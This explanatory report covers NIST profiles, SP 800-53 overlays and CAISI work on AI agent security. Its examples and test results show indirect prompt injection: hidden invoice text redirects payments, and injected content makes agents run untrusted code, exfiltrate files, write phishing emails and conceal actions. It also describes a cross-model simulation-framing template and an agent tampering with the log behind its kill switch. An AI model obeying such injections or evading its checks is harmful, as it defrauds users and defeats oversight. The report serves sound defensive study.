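# NIST profiles, control overlays and security guidance for AI agents

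## What does NIST publish, and what are profiles, controls and overlays?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its laboratories work on measurement and technical standards, from atomic clocks to encryption, and it also writes guidance on computer security and the risks of artificial intelligence. NIST is not a regulator and cannot license an AI product, inspect the company that sells it or fine anyone for ignoring its advice. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, describes NIST's task on AI as developing voluntary standards, guidelines, best practices and risk-management frameworks in collaboration with stakeholders. A statute, another agency's rule or a purchasing contract can still require people to follow a NIST document.

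### The offices that write about agents

Most of NIST's security guidance comes from the cybersecurity divisions of its Information Technology Laboratory. They maintain Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a large catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, and since 2025 they have been adapting it to AI through the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project. The same laboratory runs the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, where NIST staff and technology companies build example security set-ups for others to copy. The center hosts work on the Cyber AI Profile, a guide to cybersecurity where AI is in use. In February 2026 it also published a concept paper on how to identify software agents and limit their authority.

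The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is newer and focuses on AI models. It tests them, studies their weaknesses and drafts guidance on both. In January 2026 it issued a request for information on agent security. Agencies use these notices to ask the public for evidence and views before writing guidance or rules. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists Agent Security among the center's six technical teams as of April 2026.

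The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center stayed inside NIST but became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Its new tasks included looking for backdoors in foreign systems and opposing “burdensome and unnecessary regulation” of American technology abroad.

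Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the rebranding as another sign that the Trump administration put innovation first, but noted that the center would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. The testing did continue, according to *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), a slide presentation by two NIST staff members. It lists ten voluntary pre-release tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, some of them done before the rebranding, and evaluations of more than 20 models already on the market.

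A second renaming followed on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write “Super Intelligence” or “SI” instead of “Artificial Intelligence” or “AI”. The lawyer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order changes the term but uses the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not rewrite old regulations, contracts or other documents. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

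CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with “SI” in place of “AI”. COSAiS became COSIS on October 20, 2026, and its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, carries a notice that earlier publications remain unaltered. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still wrote “AI”. Most of NIST's documents on agents predate the order, so the names to search for are still AI, CAISI and COSAiS.

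### What an agent is, and why its tools matter

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, taking actions through tools with limited human supervision. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents similarly and also lists planning and adapting among their characteristics. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass tasks or information to one another to reach a goal.

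In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the emails that suppliers send to the accounts department, finds the invoice in each, looks up the purchase order and compares the two. If they match, the agent pays amounts up to $5,000 on its own. For larger amounts, it prepares the payment and a clerk decides whether to send it. The agent needs three tools: one to read the mailbox, one to search the order database and one to send money.

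If the company had used the same model only to summarise invoices, an error would have produced a bad summary, which the clerk might have noticed before any money moved. With the payment tool connected, the same error results in a wrong payment.

Deliberate attacks change in the same way. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, an attacker might send the invoice agent a plausible invoice with a line of white text on a white background, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that payment must go to a new account today. If the agent obeys, the attacker has stolen money without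 using a password or breaking into anything. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, the use of indirect prompt injection to make an agent take harmful actions. NIST classifies such attacks in AI 100-2 E2025, its March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Ordinary software has a similar problem. An attacker can type a database command into a web form and hope the database will execute it. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats what a visitor typed as a command. Nobody has found an equally firm separation for language models, because an email in plain English is both legitimate input and a possible instruction. Filters and better training make injection harder, but the rest of the defence has to come from limiting which accounts a misled agent can reach, how much it can spend and what it can do without approval from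 specified people. The $5,000 limit is one such defence, but it is weak by itself, because a hundred false invoices for $4,900 each would cost the company $490,000 without reaching the clerk.

In a variant of the case, one agent reads the emails and extracts the invoice data, a second matches the data to orders, and a third pays. In theory this is safer because the agent that reads strangers' emails cannot move money, but the paying agent acts on data from the other two. If the reading agent copies a false bank account number from an email, the paying agent receives it in an internal message that doesn't show where the number came from.

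### The AI Risk Management Framework and its profiles

NIST approaches such a system from two directions. The broader one is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, which Congress had called for in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework, its use is voluntary and it suits organisations of any size, in any sector and for any application. Its first part deals with how to think about AI risk and describes trustworthy systems, which are, among other things, reliable, safe, secure, transparent and fair. The second part, the Core, sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

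- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and oversight across the organisation. In the invoice case, someone has to answer for the agent's payments and have the authority to switch it off.
- **Map** means establishing where and how a system will operate and what could go wrong. Here the company would record that anyone with its email address can put text in front of the agent.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking, for instance by sending the agent a batch of forged invoices and counting how many it pays.
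- **Manage** means acting on the results, perhaps by lowering the limit or by sending every change of bank details to a clerk.

Govern applies at every stage, while an organisation can apply the other three functions to a particular system at particular stages of its life. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, which mostly describe results and let organisations choose how to achieve them, so two companies could both follow the AI RMF in good faith and protect the same invoice agent quite differently.

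A profile adapts a general framework to one technology, sector or use. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST published as AI 600-1 in July 2024, applies the AI RMF to models that produce text, images and other content. NIST also writes profiles of other frameworks, so a profile about AI is not necessarily based on the AI RMF. The Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing cyber risk, and SP 800-218A adapts a framework for secure software development to generative AI.

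NIST is revising the AI RMF. The White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The 2023 version remains current until the new one appears.

### The SP 800-53 catalogue

The second direction is more concrete. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, is now in its fifth revision, with a minor update (Release 5.2.0) of August 27, 2025. It consists of controls. A control is one security or privacy safeguard, and NIST groups the controls into 20 families with two-letter codes, such as AC for Access Control and SC for System and Communications Protection. (SI has long been the code for System and Information Integrity, so since autumn 2026 the letters have had two meanings at NIST.)

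Many controls have control enhancements, which are additions that strengthen the base control and are numbered in brackets. The Boundary Protection control, SC-7, has enhancements numbered up to 29 in NIST's full catalogue. One of them, SC-7(10), is about preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from a system.

AC-6, Least Privilege, shows how an entry works. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, gives its one-sentence control statement, which requires an organisation to limit the access of “users (or processes acting on behalf of users)” to what they need for their assigned tasks. An invoice agent is a process acting on behalf of the accounts department, so AC-6 applies to it without modification.

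A discussion follows the statement to help organisations apply the control. In it, NIST advises that system processes should run with no more privilege than their function needs, and that organisations should consider creating additional roles and accounts to achieve this. For the company with the invoice agent, this would mean giving the agent its own account instead of a clerk's login, and not letting it edit supplier records.

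The statement of AC-6 has no blanks, but some of its enhancements have blanks, called parameters, that the organisation fills in. In AC-6(2), as reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AC-6(2)*, the blank stands for “organization-defined security functions or security-relevant information”. People with access to whatever the organisation enters there must use an ordinary account for their other work. If the company entered the setting that fixes the $5,000 limit, an administrator who can change that setting could no longer run the agent under their administrator account, where a hijacked agent might raise its own limit.

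Least privilege limits the damage from a hijacking, but it does little to prevent one. The agent's assigned task is to pay invoices of up to $5,000. If an attacker tricks it into paying a false invoice for $4,900, the agent stays within its privileges, and the company loses the money despite complying with AC-6.

### Baselines, tailoring and overlays

Organisations usually start with a baseline, a set of controls for a system's impact level, rather than applying the entire catalogue to every system. NIST lists the baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. The impact levels come from FIPS 199, a 2004 federal standard. An agency separately rates the harm that would result if information leaked (loss of confidentiality), if someone corrupted it (loss of integrity) or if it could not be reached (loss of availability). A limited adverse effect is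 rated low, a serious one moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one high. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline for the whole system.

A federal office with an invoice agent might rate confidentiality and availability as low but integrity as moderate, because false payments could do it serious financial harm. It would then start from the moderate baseline. NIST includes AC-6 only in the moderate and high baselines, so the office would have started without that control if it had rated all three as low. The ratings measure how much harm a failure would do and don't directly depend on whether a person or software makes the decisions, so a small agent with a payment tool can start with fewer restrictions than its independence would suggest.

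Tailoring can correct this. It means adjusting controls to a system by adding, removing, specifying or explaining them. Pillitteri and Vassilev mention four ways to modify a control: deciding where it applies, choosing a compensating control in its place, assigning values to its parameters and adding details on how to implement it. The office could add AC-6 to its low baseline and write down what “necessary” access means for software that pays bills.

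An overlay is a set of controls already selected and adjusted for one technology or situation, so that organisations running similar systems don't each have to repeat that work. They can use it with a baseline or in place of one. Anyone can write an overlay, including agencies, industry groups and NIST itself.

COSAiS is to produce overlays for five uses of AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. Pillitteri and Vassilev justify the project partly by arguing that existing AI guidance is often very high-level and hard to assess consistently. An assessor can check whether an agent's account can edit supplier records much more easily than whether the agent is "trustworthy". Pillitteri and Vassilev also expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any other software. This is plausible for accounts and access rights, but less obvious for prompt injection, where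 the older remedy of separating commands from data is not available.

So far, NIST's documents specifically about agents are plans, early papers or questions to the public. The finalized documents cover AI or computer security in general.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 (control catalogue) | September 2020; Release 5.2.0 in August 2025 | Final |
| SP 800-53B (baselines) | October 2020 | Final |
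| AI RMF 1.0 | January 2023 | Final, under revision |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | July 2024 | Final |
| Taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2 E2025) | March 2025 | Final |
| COSAiS concept paper | August 2025 | Concept paper |
| Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 | Preliminary draft |
| COSAiS outline for predictive AI | January 2026 | Discussion draft |
| CAISI request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Request for comment |
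| Concept paper on agent identity and authority | February 2026 | Concept paper |
| COSAiS overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems | No date | Planned |

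## What does the Generative AI Profile ask for, and does it cover agents?

NIST published the Generative AI Profile, formally *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, on July 26, 2024. It describes twelve risks and suggests what organisations can do about them. At the time, most people used language models to draft text and answer questions, and few gave them a payment tool. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for the Profile. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST has kept the Profile, and a company with an AI agent has no later NIST profile of the AI RMF to use instead.

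### How NIST built the Profile

The twelve risks are those that generative AI creates or makes worse. Six concern content a model might produce: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confident falsehoods, which NIST calls confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful material; disinformation; copies of other people's intellectual property; and obscene or abusive images. The other six are data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias, human-AI configuration, information security, and value chain and component integration. NIST included only risks for which it had evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

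The suggested actions take up more than half of the document. There are 212 of them, in tables that each belong to one AI RMF subcategory. Each action has an identifier such as GV-1.3-007, where GV stands for Govern (MP, MS and MG are Map, Measure and Manage), 1.3 is the subcategory, and 007 marks the seventh action under it. The result described in Govern 1.3 is that the organisation has a way of deciding how much risk management it needs, given how much risk it will tolerate. GV-1.3-007 is one step towards that result, a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. NIST lists the risks each action addresses beside it, and the kinds of work involved, such as procurement or monitoring, below each table.

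NIST wrote actions for 49 subcategories and none for the rest. The public working group that advised it had looked at only four topics: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents and content provenance (where a text, image or recording came from and who has changed it). That choice shaped the 212 actions, of which more than 30 mention provenance and only one mentions AI agents. The one that does, MS-2.7-001, lists "autonomous agents" as a security threat, between reverse engineering and model theft. The wording suggests an agent that attacks a company, rather than one the company runs.

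### The risks that matter most for an agent

The Profile comes closest to covering agents under information security. NIST describes both direct prompt injection, which an attacker types into the system, and indirect prompt injection, which researchers had already used to steal proprietary data and run malicious code on someone else's machine. In MS-2.7-007, NIST suggests red-teaming, or attacking one's own system to find weaknesses, with prompt injection among the attacks to try. A company that read the Profile closely in 2024 would therefore have known about agent hijacking, although the Profile doesn't use that term.

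Value chain and component integration is the risk from parts whose origin or quality a user cannot trace. An invoice agent has several such parts, because one company trains the model, another supplies the connector to the mailbox and a bank runs the payment service. Under GV-6.1-009, the buyer would extend its supplier checks to embedded AI and keep monitoring third-party tools after the purchase. Under GV-6.2-001, it would identify where it relies too heavily on outside data and find fallbacks.

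In a discussion of incident disclosure, an appendix to the Profile covers plugins, the usual word in 2024 for tools that outsiders supplied to a model. NIST warns that material delivered through plugins often has "inconsistent or insufficient access control", which is a fair description of what makes agents dangerous. But the remedy it gives is to document and review the plugins, which helps people trace an incident after it has caused harm.

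Human-AI configuration is NIST's name for how a person and an AI system work together. One of its risks is automation bias, which is excessive deference to automated systems. A clerk who has approved 200 correct payments in a row may approve the next one without opening the invoice. GV-3.2-003 calls for policies on acceptable arrangements between people and AI, including for decision-making tasks, and MP-3.4-005 calls for tracking how those arrangements turn out. Both help with payments above $5,000. The clerk doesn't see payments below that limit, so training against automation bias can't help with them.

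NIST treats confabulation similarly, as a danger that arises when users believe false content and act on it or pass it on. Its example is a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis from a faulty summary of a patient's records. An agent can cause harm without anyone believing the false content. If the model misreads $480 as $4,800 and the payment tool accepts the number, the money is gone before anyone sees the figure. The company would check the sources a system cites before and after deployment under MS-2.5-003, and monitor the running system for confabulations under MG-4.1-002. The invoice agent's sources are the invoice and the purchase order, and ordinary software could compare the two amounts before each payment without using the model.

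The profile's section on data privacy is mostly about training. Models can reveal personal data that they memorised, or infer private facts by combining scattered ones. With an agent the risk is simpler, because its job already gives it access to private data. The invoice agent reads a mailbox containing prices, contracts and bank details. It cannot send email, but every payment includes a reference line, and a hijacked agent could write a competitor's price there. In MP-4.1-009, NIST suggests ways of detecting sensitive data in generated text, images, video or audio. These would also work on reference lines, if the company realised that a payment can send text to outsiders.

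### Six actions for the invoice agent

The table applies six of the 212 actions to the invoice agent. The right-hand column is an illustration, and another company could reasonably fill it in differently.

| Action | NIST's suggestion, in short | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.6-003 | Record known issues, oversight roles and the version of the underlying model in the inventory of AI systems | Give the agent its own entry, with the model version, the manager who answers for it and every injection test it has failed |
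| GV-4.2-003 | Include downstream impacts, such as those of third-party plugins, in the impact documentation | Write down what each tool can do, including that the payment tool can send $5,000 without a clerk |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system against attacks such as prompt injection | Email it forged invoices with hidden instructions, vary the wording and count how many change a payment |
| MS-4.2-004 | Monitor and document cases in which people or other systems override the AI's decisions | Log each payment that the clerk refuses and look for a pattern |
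| MG-2.4-004 | Set criteria for deactivating the system and review them regularly | Decide in advance that, say, two payments to newly changed bank accounts in one day switch the agent off |
| GV-6.2-006 | Test fallback arrangements, which may include manual processing | Rehearse a day on which clerks pay all invoices by hand |

A company that did all six would be safer than most. Suppose an attacker then sends the false invoice for $4,900, with a new bank account in white text. The red-team exercise would probably have shown beforehand that such an email can work, and the deactivation rule would stop the agent after the second payment, but the first payment would still go out. A rule that a clerk must confirm every change of bank details would prevent it. None of the 212 actions contains such a rule or anything close to it, though a sensible team would think of it after seeing the test results.

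In GV-1.6-002, NIST suggests defining exemptions from the AI inventory for generative AI embedded in application software. An agent added as a new feature of an accounting package fits that description, so a company could follow the Profile and still leave the agent off its inventory, in which case it might never run the tests on it.

NIST also acknowledges in the Profile that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or may not match the conditions in which people will use a system. The mismatch is worse for agents, because their behaviour depends on the live mailboxes and databases they use as well as on the model. NIST was still working on the problem in autumn 2026. Its Information Technology Laboratory took public comments until October 6 on the TEVV-Athlon Framework for evaluating AI systems (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation).

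### What the Profile leaves out

Tool permissions are the largest gap. No action suggests limiting which tools a model may call or what it may do with them. The phrase "access controls" occurs in just one action, MS-2.7-005, where NIST mentions them as a way to support content provenance. Organisations that already have good security rules can work around this gap, because MP-4.1-003 suggests connecting AI policies to existing IT governance. A federal office that applies SP 800-53 would restrict the agent's account under AC-6, Least Privilege. A small firm without a control catalogue would get no help with tool permissions.

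The Profile also leaves out delegated authority. The invoice agent spends the company's money on behalf of the accounts department, and somebody has to decide how much of the department's authority it gets and when that authority ends. The bank may also want to know whether a person or an agent gave the order. The Profile's actions on roles, such as those under Govern 2.1 and 3.2, divide responsibility among people and teams. They help establish who answers for the agent, but they don't cover how the agent shows whose authority it is using. NIST took up that question in its February 2026 concept paper.

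Many agents also keep a memory, notes that they save after one task and read before the next. An attacker can exploit this by planting a false note. If the invoice agent reads a forged email in March and records that a supplier has changed banks, it may pay the wrong account in April. The Profile covers a related risk, data poisoning, but NIST defines that as tampering with a model's training data, and the agent's memory grows after training. MG-3.1-003 comes a little closer, because it suggests reassessing a model's risks after adding retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up stored documents before it answers. But this is a one-time review, and the agent's memory changes daily.

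The Profile has plenty on stopping a system but little on stopping a single irreversible action. GV-1.7-001 covers the ability to deactivate a system, MG-2.4-002 the escalation of incidents and MG-2.3-001 plans for recovery. MS-2.6-005 suggests verifying that the system can recover from errors and repair them. These measures suit a chatbot, whose operator can take it offline and correct the bad answer, but an agent's bank transfer to a thief may be beyond recovery within an hour. An operator of agents would want to sort possible actions by how easily someone can undo them and require approval for the hardest to undo. The Profile doesn't suggest this. MG-3.2-008 does suggest human review where a model performs poorly, but only of generated content.

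The Profile does slightly better on agents that instruct other agents. Under MP-2.2-001, an organisation would document which upstream data sources a system relies on and whether other systems depend on it. For the three-agent version of the invoice case, this would produce a diagram that runs from the reading agent to the matching agent to the paying agent, showing that a stranger's email reaches the payment tool in two steps. The diagram would not settle whether the paying agent should trust a message merely because it came from another agent in the chain, or how it could recognise a forged one.

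The Profile supplements the AI RMF, whose broader suggestions still apply to agents. NIST promised to add risks in future revisions as evidence for them appeared, but it has not revised the Profile since.

### Outside profiles for agents

The most direct attempt to fill the gap is the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley published in February 2026 as an extension of the AI RMF. It is an academic proposal with no official standing at NIST. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that its six authors, including Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman, argue that model-centred approaches are inadequate for systems that make their own decisions and set their own sub-goals. For example, tests of the invoice agent's model alone might find nothing wrong,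 because the danger comes from connecting that model to a public mailbox and a bank account.

The Berkeley profile covers several risks that are absent from NIST's twelve. They include self-replication and the subversion of oversight, in which an agent evades or weakens the checks on it. Others arise only between agents, such as collusion and the spread of misinformation from one agent to the next, as when the reading agent passes on the false account number. NIST would probably have classed some of these risks as speculative in 2024.

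Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts the risks but argues that the Berkeley controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". It argues that Berkeley kept an architecture suited to a single model giving a single answer, despite acknowledging the tension. The objection also applies to the actions NIST asks for. Suppose the company switches the agent off once it has changed two bank accounts in a day. If the agent has permission to edit the log used to count those changes, a hijacked agent can keep the count at one and avoid being switched off.

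The strength of the objection depends on where the switch is. The objection is serious if the rule exists only in a policy document or in the agent's own instructions. It is much weaker if separate software counts the changes and the agent's account cannot access that software, which is another application of least privilege. Profiles could address much of the criticism by stating which controls the agent must not be able to access.

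Governments have also written guidance on agents outside the AI RMF. *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (giovannicoletta, 2026) compares the Berkeley profile with a framework from Singapore and finds that both emphasize human oversight and accountability. On April 30, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published guidance on adopting agents, which sorts the risks into five categories, according to Openlayer's *Agentic AI Risk* (2026).

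A bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), goes further into the questions NIST left open. Its late 2026 framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) covers agents in payments, credit decisions and other uses. The first component is a defined purpose and permitted use for each system. One section covers human-in-the-loop controls, where a person approves an action before it happens, and human-on-the-loop controls, where a person watches and can step in. The framework also sorts agents into risk tiers. A bank with an invoice agent would find more guidance on the $5,000 limit there than in NIST's 212 actions.

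### Can anyone check whether a company follows the Profile?

NIST wrote its actions at very different levels of detail. MS-2.7-007 names particular attacks to try, so an auditor can ask for the results. MS-2.7-009 suggests regularly verifying that security measures remain effective, but it doesn't specify how often, which measures to check or how to test them, so a company could satisfy it with an annual memo. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) observed that the actions are wide-ranging because they have to serve every sector, and that applying them may take experience in governance, system design and testing. Few companies that buy an agent to pay their bills have all three kinds of experience. Pillitteri and Vassilev's complaint about high-level AI guidance applies to much of the Profile.

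The defence is that NIST never expected anyone to carry out all 212 actions. It defines a profile as an application of the framework that depends on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources, and says that "not every suggested action applies to every AI Actor". A company that rents a model has no use for MP-4.1-004, which is about documenting how developers choose training data. On this account, the wording is general because one document has to cover both image generators and payment agents, and whoever selects the actions is responsible for making them specific.

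That is a good answer to the complaint about length, but it makes use of the Profile harder to check. Two companies can select different actions, interpret them differently and both truthfully say they use the Profile. An outsider could compare them only if each recorded which actions it chose, what it did about them and why it left out the rest. The Profile doesn't require such a record, and this matters more now that a Texas statute names the Profile.

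Others have tried to make the actions more precise by matching them to controls that an auditor can examine. The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* links NIST's subcategories and actions to controls in the framework's own catalogue. The links are loose, however. The mapping describes the first ones as "intersects with", meaning that the two items overlap and neither contains the other, so a company could satisfy the control and still miss part of the action. It also links both subcategory Govern 1.1 and its only action, GV-1.1-001, to the same compliance control, with no separate match for the action's specific mention of privacy, copyright and intellectual property law. Nor can the mapping produce controls for an agent's tool permissions or memory, because the actions do not mention them.

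### The revision of the AI RMF

The Profile is based on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST has not yet released the planned revision, which is to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change, the three topics named in the AI Action Plan. In late August 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described the revision as in progress, and the laboratory's AI program page, updated on September 30, did not announce its release. The first version took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations. Deleting three topics should take less time, so the delay may mean that NIST is changing more, but it has not published a draft to confirm this.

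The Profile itself has not changed. In August 2026, NIST's catalogue entry for it (Autio, Schwartz et al., 2024) still had the original date. The Action Plan's instruction concerns the AI RMF, but the same topics appear throughout the Profile. Its twelve risks include environmental impacts and information integrity, which covers misinformation and disinformation, and MP-1.2-001 calls for teams that include a range of demographic groups.

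Removing these passages would do little direct harm to operators of agents, who depend more on the parts about security and suppliers. But NIST also attached the information integrity label to actions that have little to do with misinformation. It is the only risk label on MS-4.2-004, which covers logging human overrides, and on MP-2.2-002, which covers how a system interacts with external networks. If NIST deleted the risk and every action labeled only with it, the profile would lose two of its most useful actions for agents.

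### A profile for critical infrastructure

The next profile of the AI RMF may mention agents from the start. On April 7, 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, the systems that supply things like power and water. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) covers ordinary IT as well as operational technology and industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. The finished profile is meant to point operators to specific risk management practices and help them state their requirements to developers and suppliers. NIST's *Concept Note* page lists greater confidence in deploying "AI agents and tools" as one of the profile's aims.

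*NIST to Develop of Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, lists possible uses that include optimisation systems that keep working at a reduced level in bad conditions and alert their human supervisors. Requiring this of agents would be new. The Generative AI Profile deals at length with switching a system off, but an operator cannot simply switch off the software that balances a power grid, and would need an agent that can fall back to a safer mode and hand over to a person. NIST has invited operators, suppliers and others to join a community of interest and comment as the work proceeds. On September 30, 2026, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) topic page still listed the project as a concept note.

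## How vulnerable are agents in NIST's own tests and attack taxonomy?

NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests testing systems with prompt injection but gives no figures on how often such attacks work. NIST's AI center, then the US AI Safety Institute, published its first measurements for agents in January 2025.

### The hijacking tests of January 2025

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests that the center's staff ran with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings, each with its own tools: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In every test, the agent gets a legitimate task from its user and, while working on it, reads material in which an attacker has hidden a second task. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

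The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024 and which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than most models. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then held a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute and wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on other office tasks, to check that the attacks didn't depend on one task. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for.

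Both measurements used the same model, so a company that had seen only the 11% result would have badly underestimated what a few specialists could do to its agent.

CAISI also tested more serious attacks than those in AgentDojo. These tried to make the agent download a program from an untrusted address and run it on the user's computer, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting. The agent frequently complied with each type of attack. NIST published the extended test code, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, for other researchers to use.

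A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same input, so an attack that fails once may work later. Across five attacker's tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the staff tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, practically all the attacks would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so the agent must have resisted some of them almost every time. Still, an attacker can easily retry, for example by sending the invoice agent 25 emails instead of one.

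The five tasks behind the average also had very different results. The agent often ran the malicious script, which could give an attacker access to the rest of the computer. It rarely finished stealing a user's largest files, but CAISI warned against ignoring that attack because a single success would do great harm.

### The red-teaming competition

These tests involved one model and a small team. For a broader comparison, CAISI joined a public competition that the security company Gray Swan first held in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeding 8,648 times. CAISI helped design the analysis and was to receive the competition data for its own tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security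 from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for purposes such as shopping, health care or finance; in 15, it worked on software; and in eight, it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. A participant normally had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of this out of its final answer to the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would have seen an ordinary list of urgent emails and missed the deadline.

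Participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Agents with tools, the group that includes the invoice agent, were the easiest to hijack, at 4.82% of attempts, compared with 2.51% for coding agents.

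A buyer can't infer security from a model's general ability. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a difficult science test and found a weak correlation (r = -0.31) that was not statistically significant. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. CAISI also points to its separate evaluation, which found that attackers could hijack models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek more easily than leading American ones.

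Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks because participants knew more than most real attackers do. They could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which may have made them weaker.

The headline rates may be too low for the invoice agent, though, because they exclude most attacks that the agent's final answer would have revealed, and nobody reads that answer before the agent pays a small bill. When unconcealed attacks are included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the most robust models did so in 1% to 3%.

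### How attacks carry over between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. The attacks transferred mainly from more robust models to less robust ones. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

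Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with few changes. One participant wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template, which presented the situation to the model as a simulation. Variants of the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. If so, a company that runs agents on two different models gets less protection than it expects, because the same attack may fool both.

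An earlier Gray Swan competition had a similar format, and the two are easy to confuse. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the earlier competition covered 22 models and drew 1.8 million attacks, more than 60,000 of which succeeded.

### Tests of newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the 81% is a historical figure. Gray Swan has turned the later competition into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and names CAISI, under its new name, as a partner.

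Leading models have become much better at resisting known attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that, by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In the first round of such tests, 45% of the attacks had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

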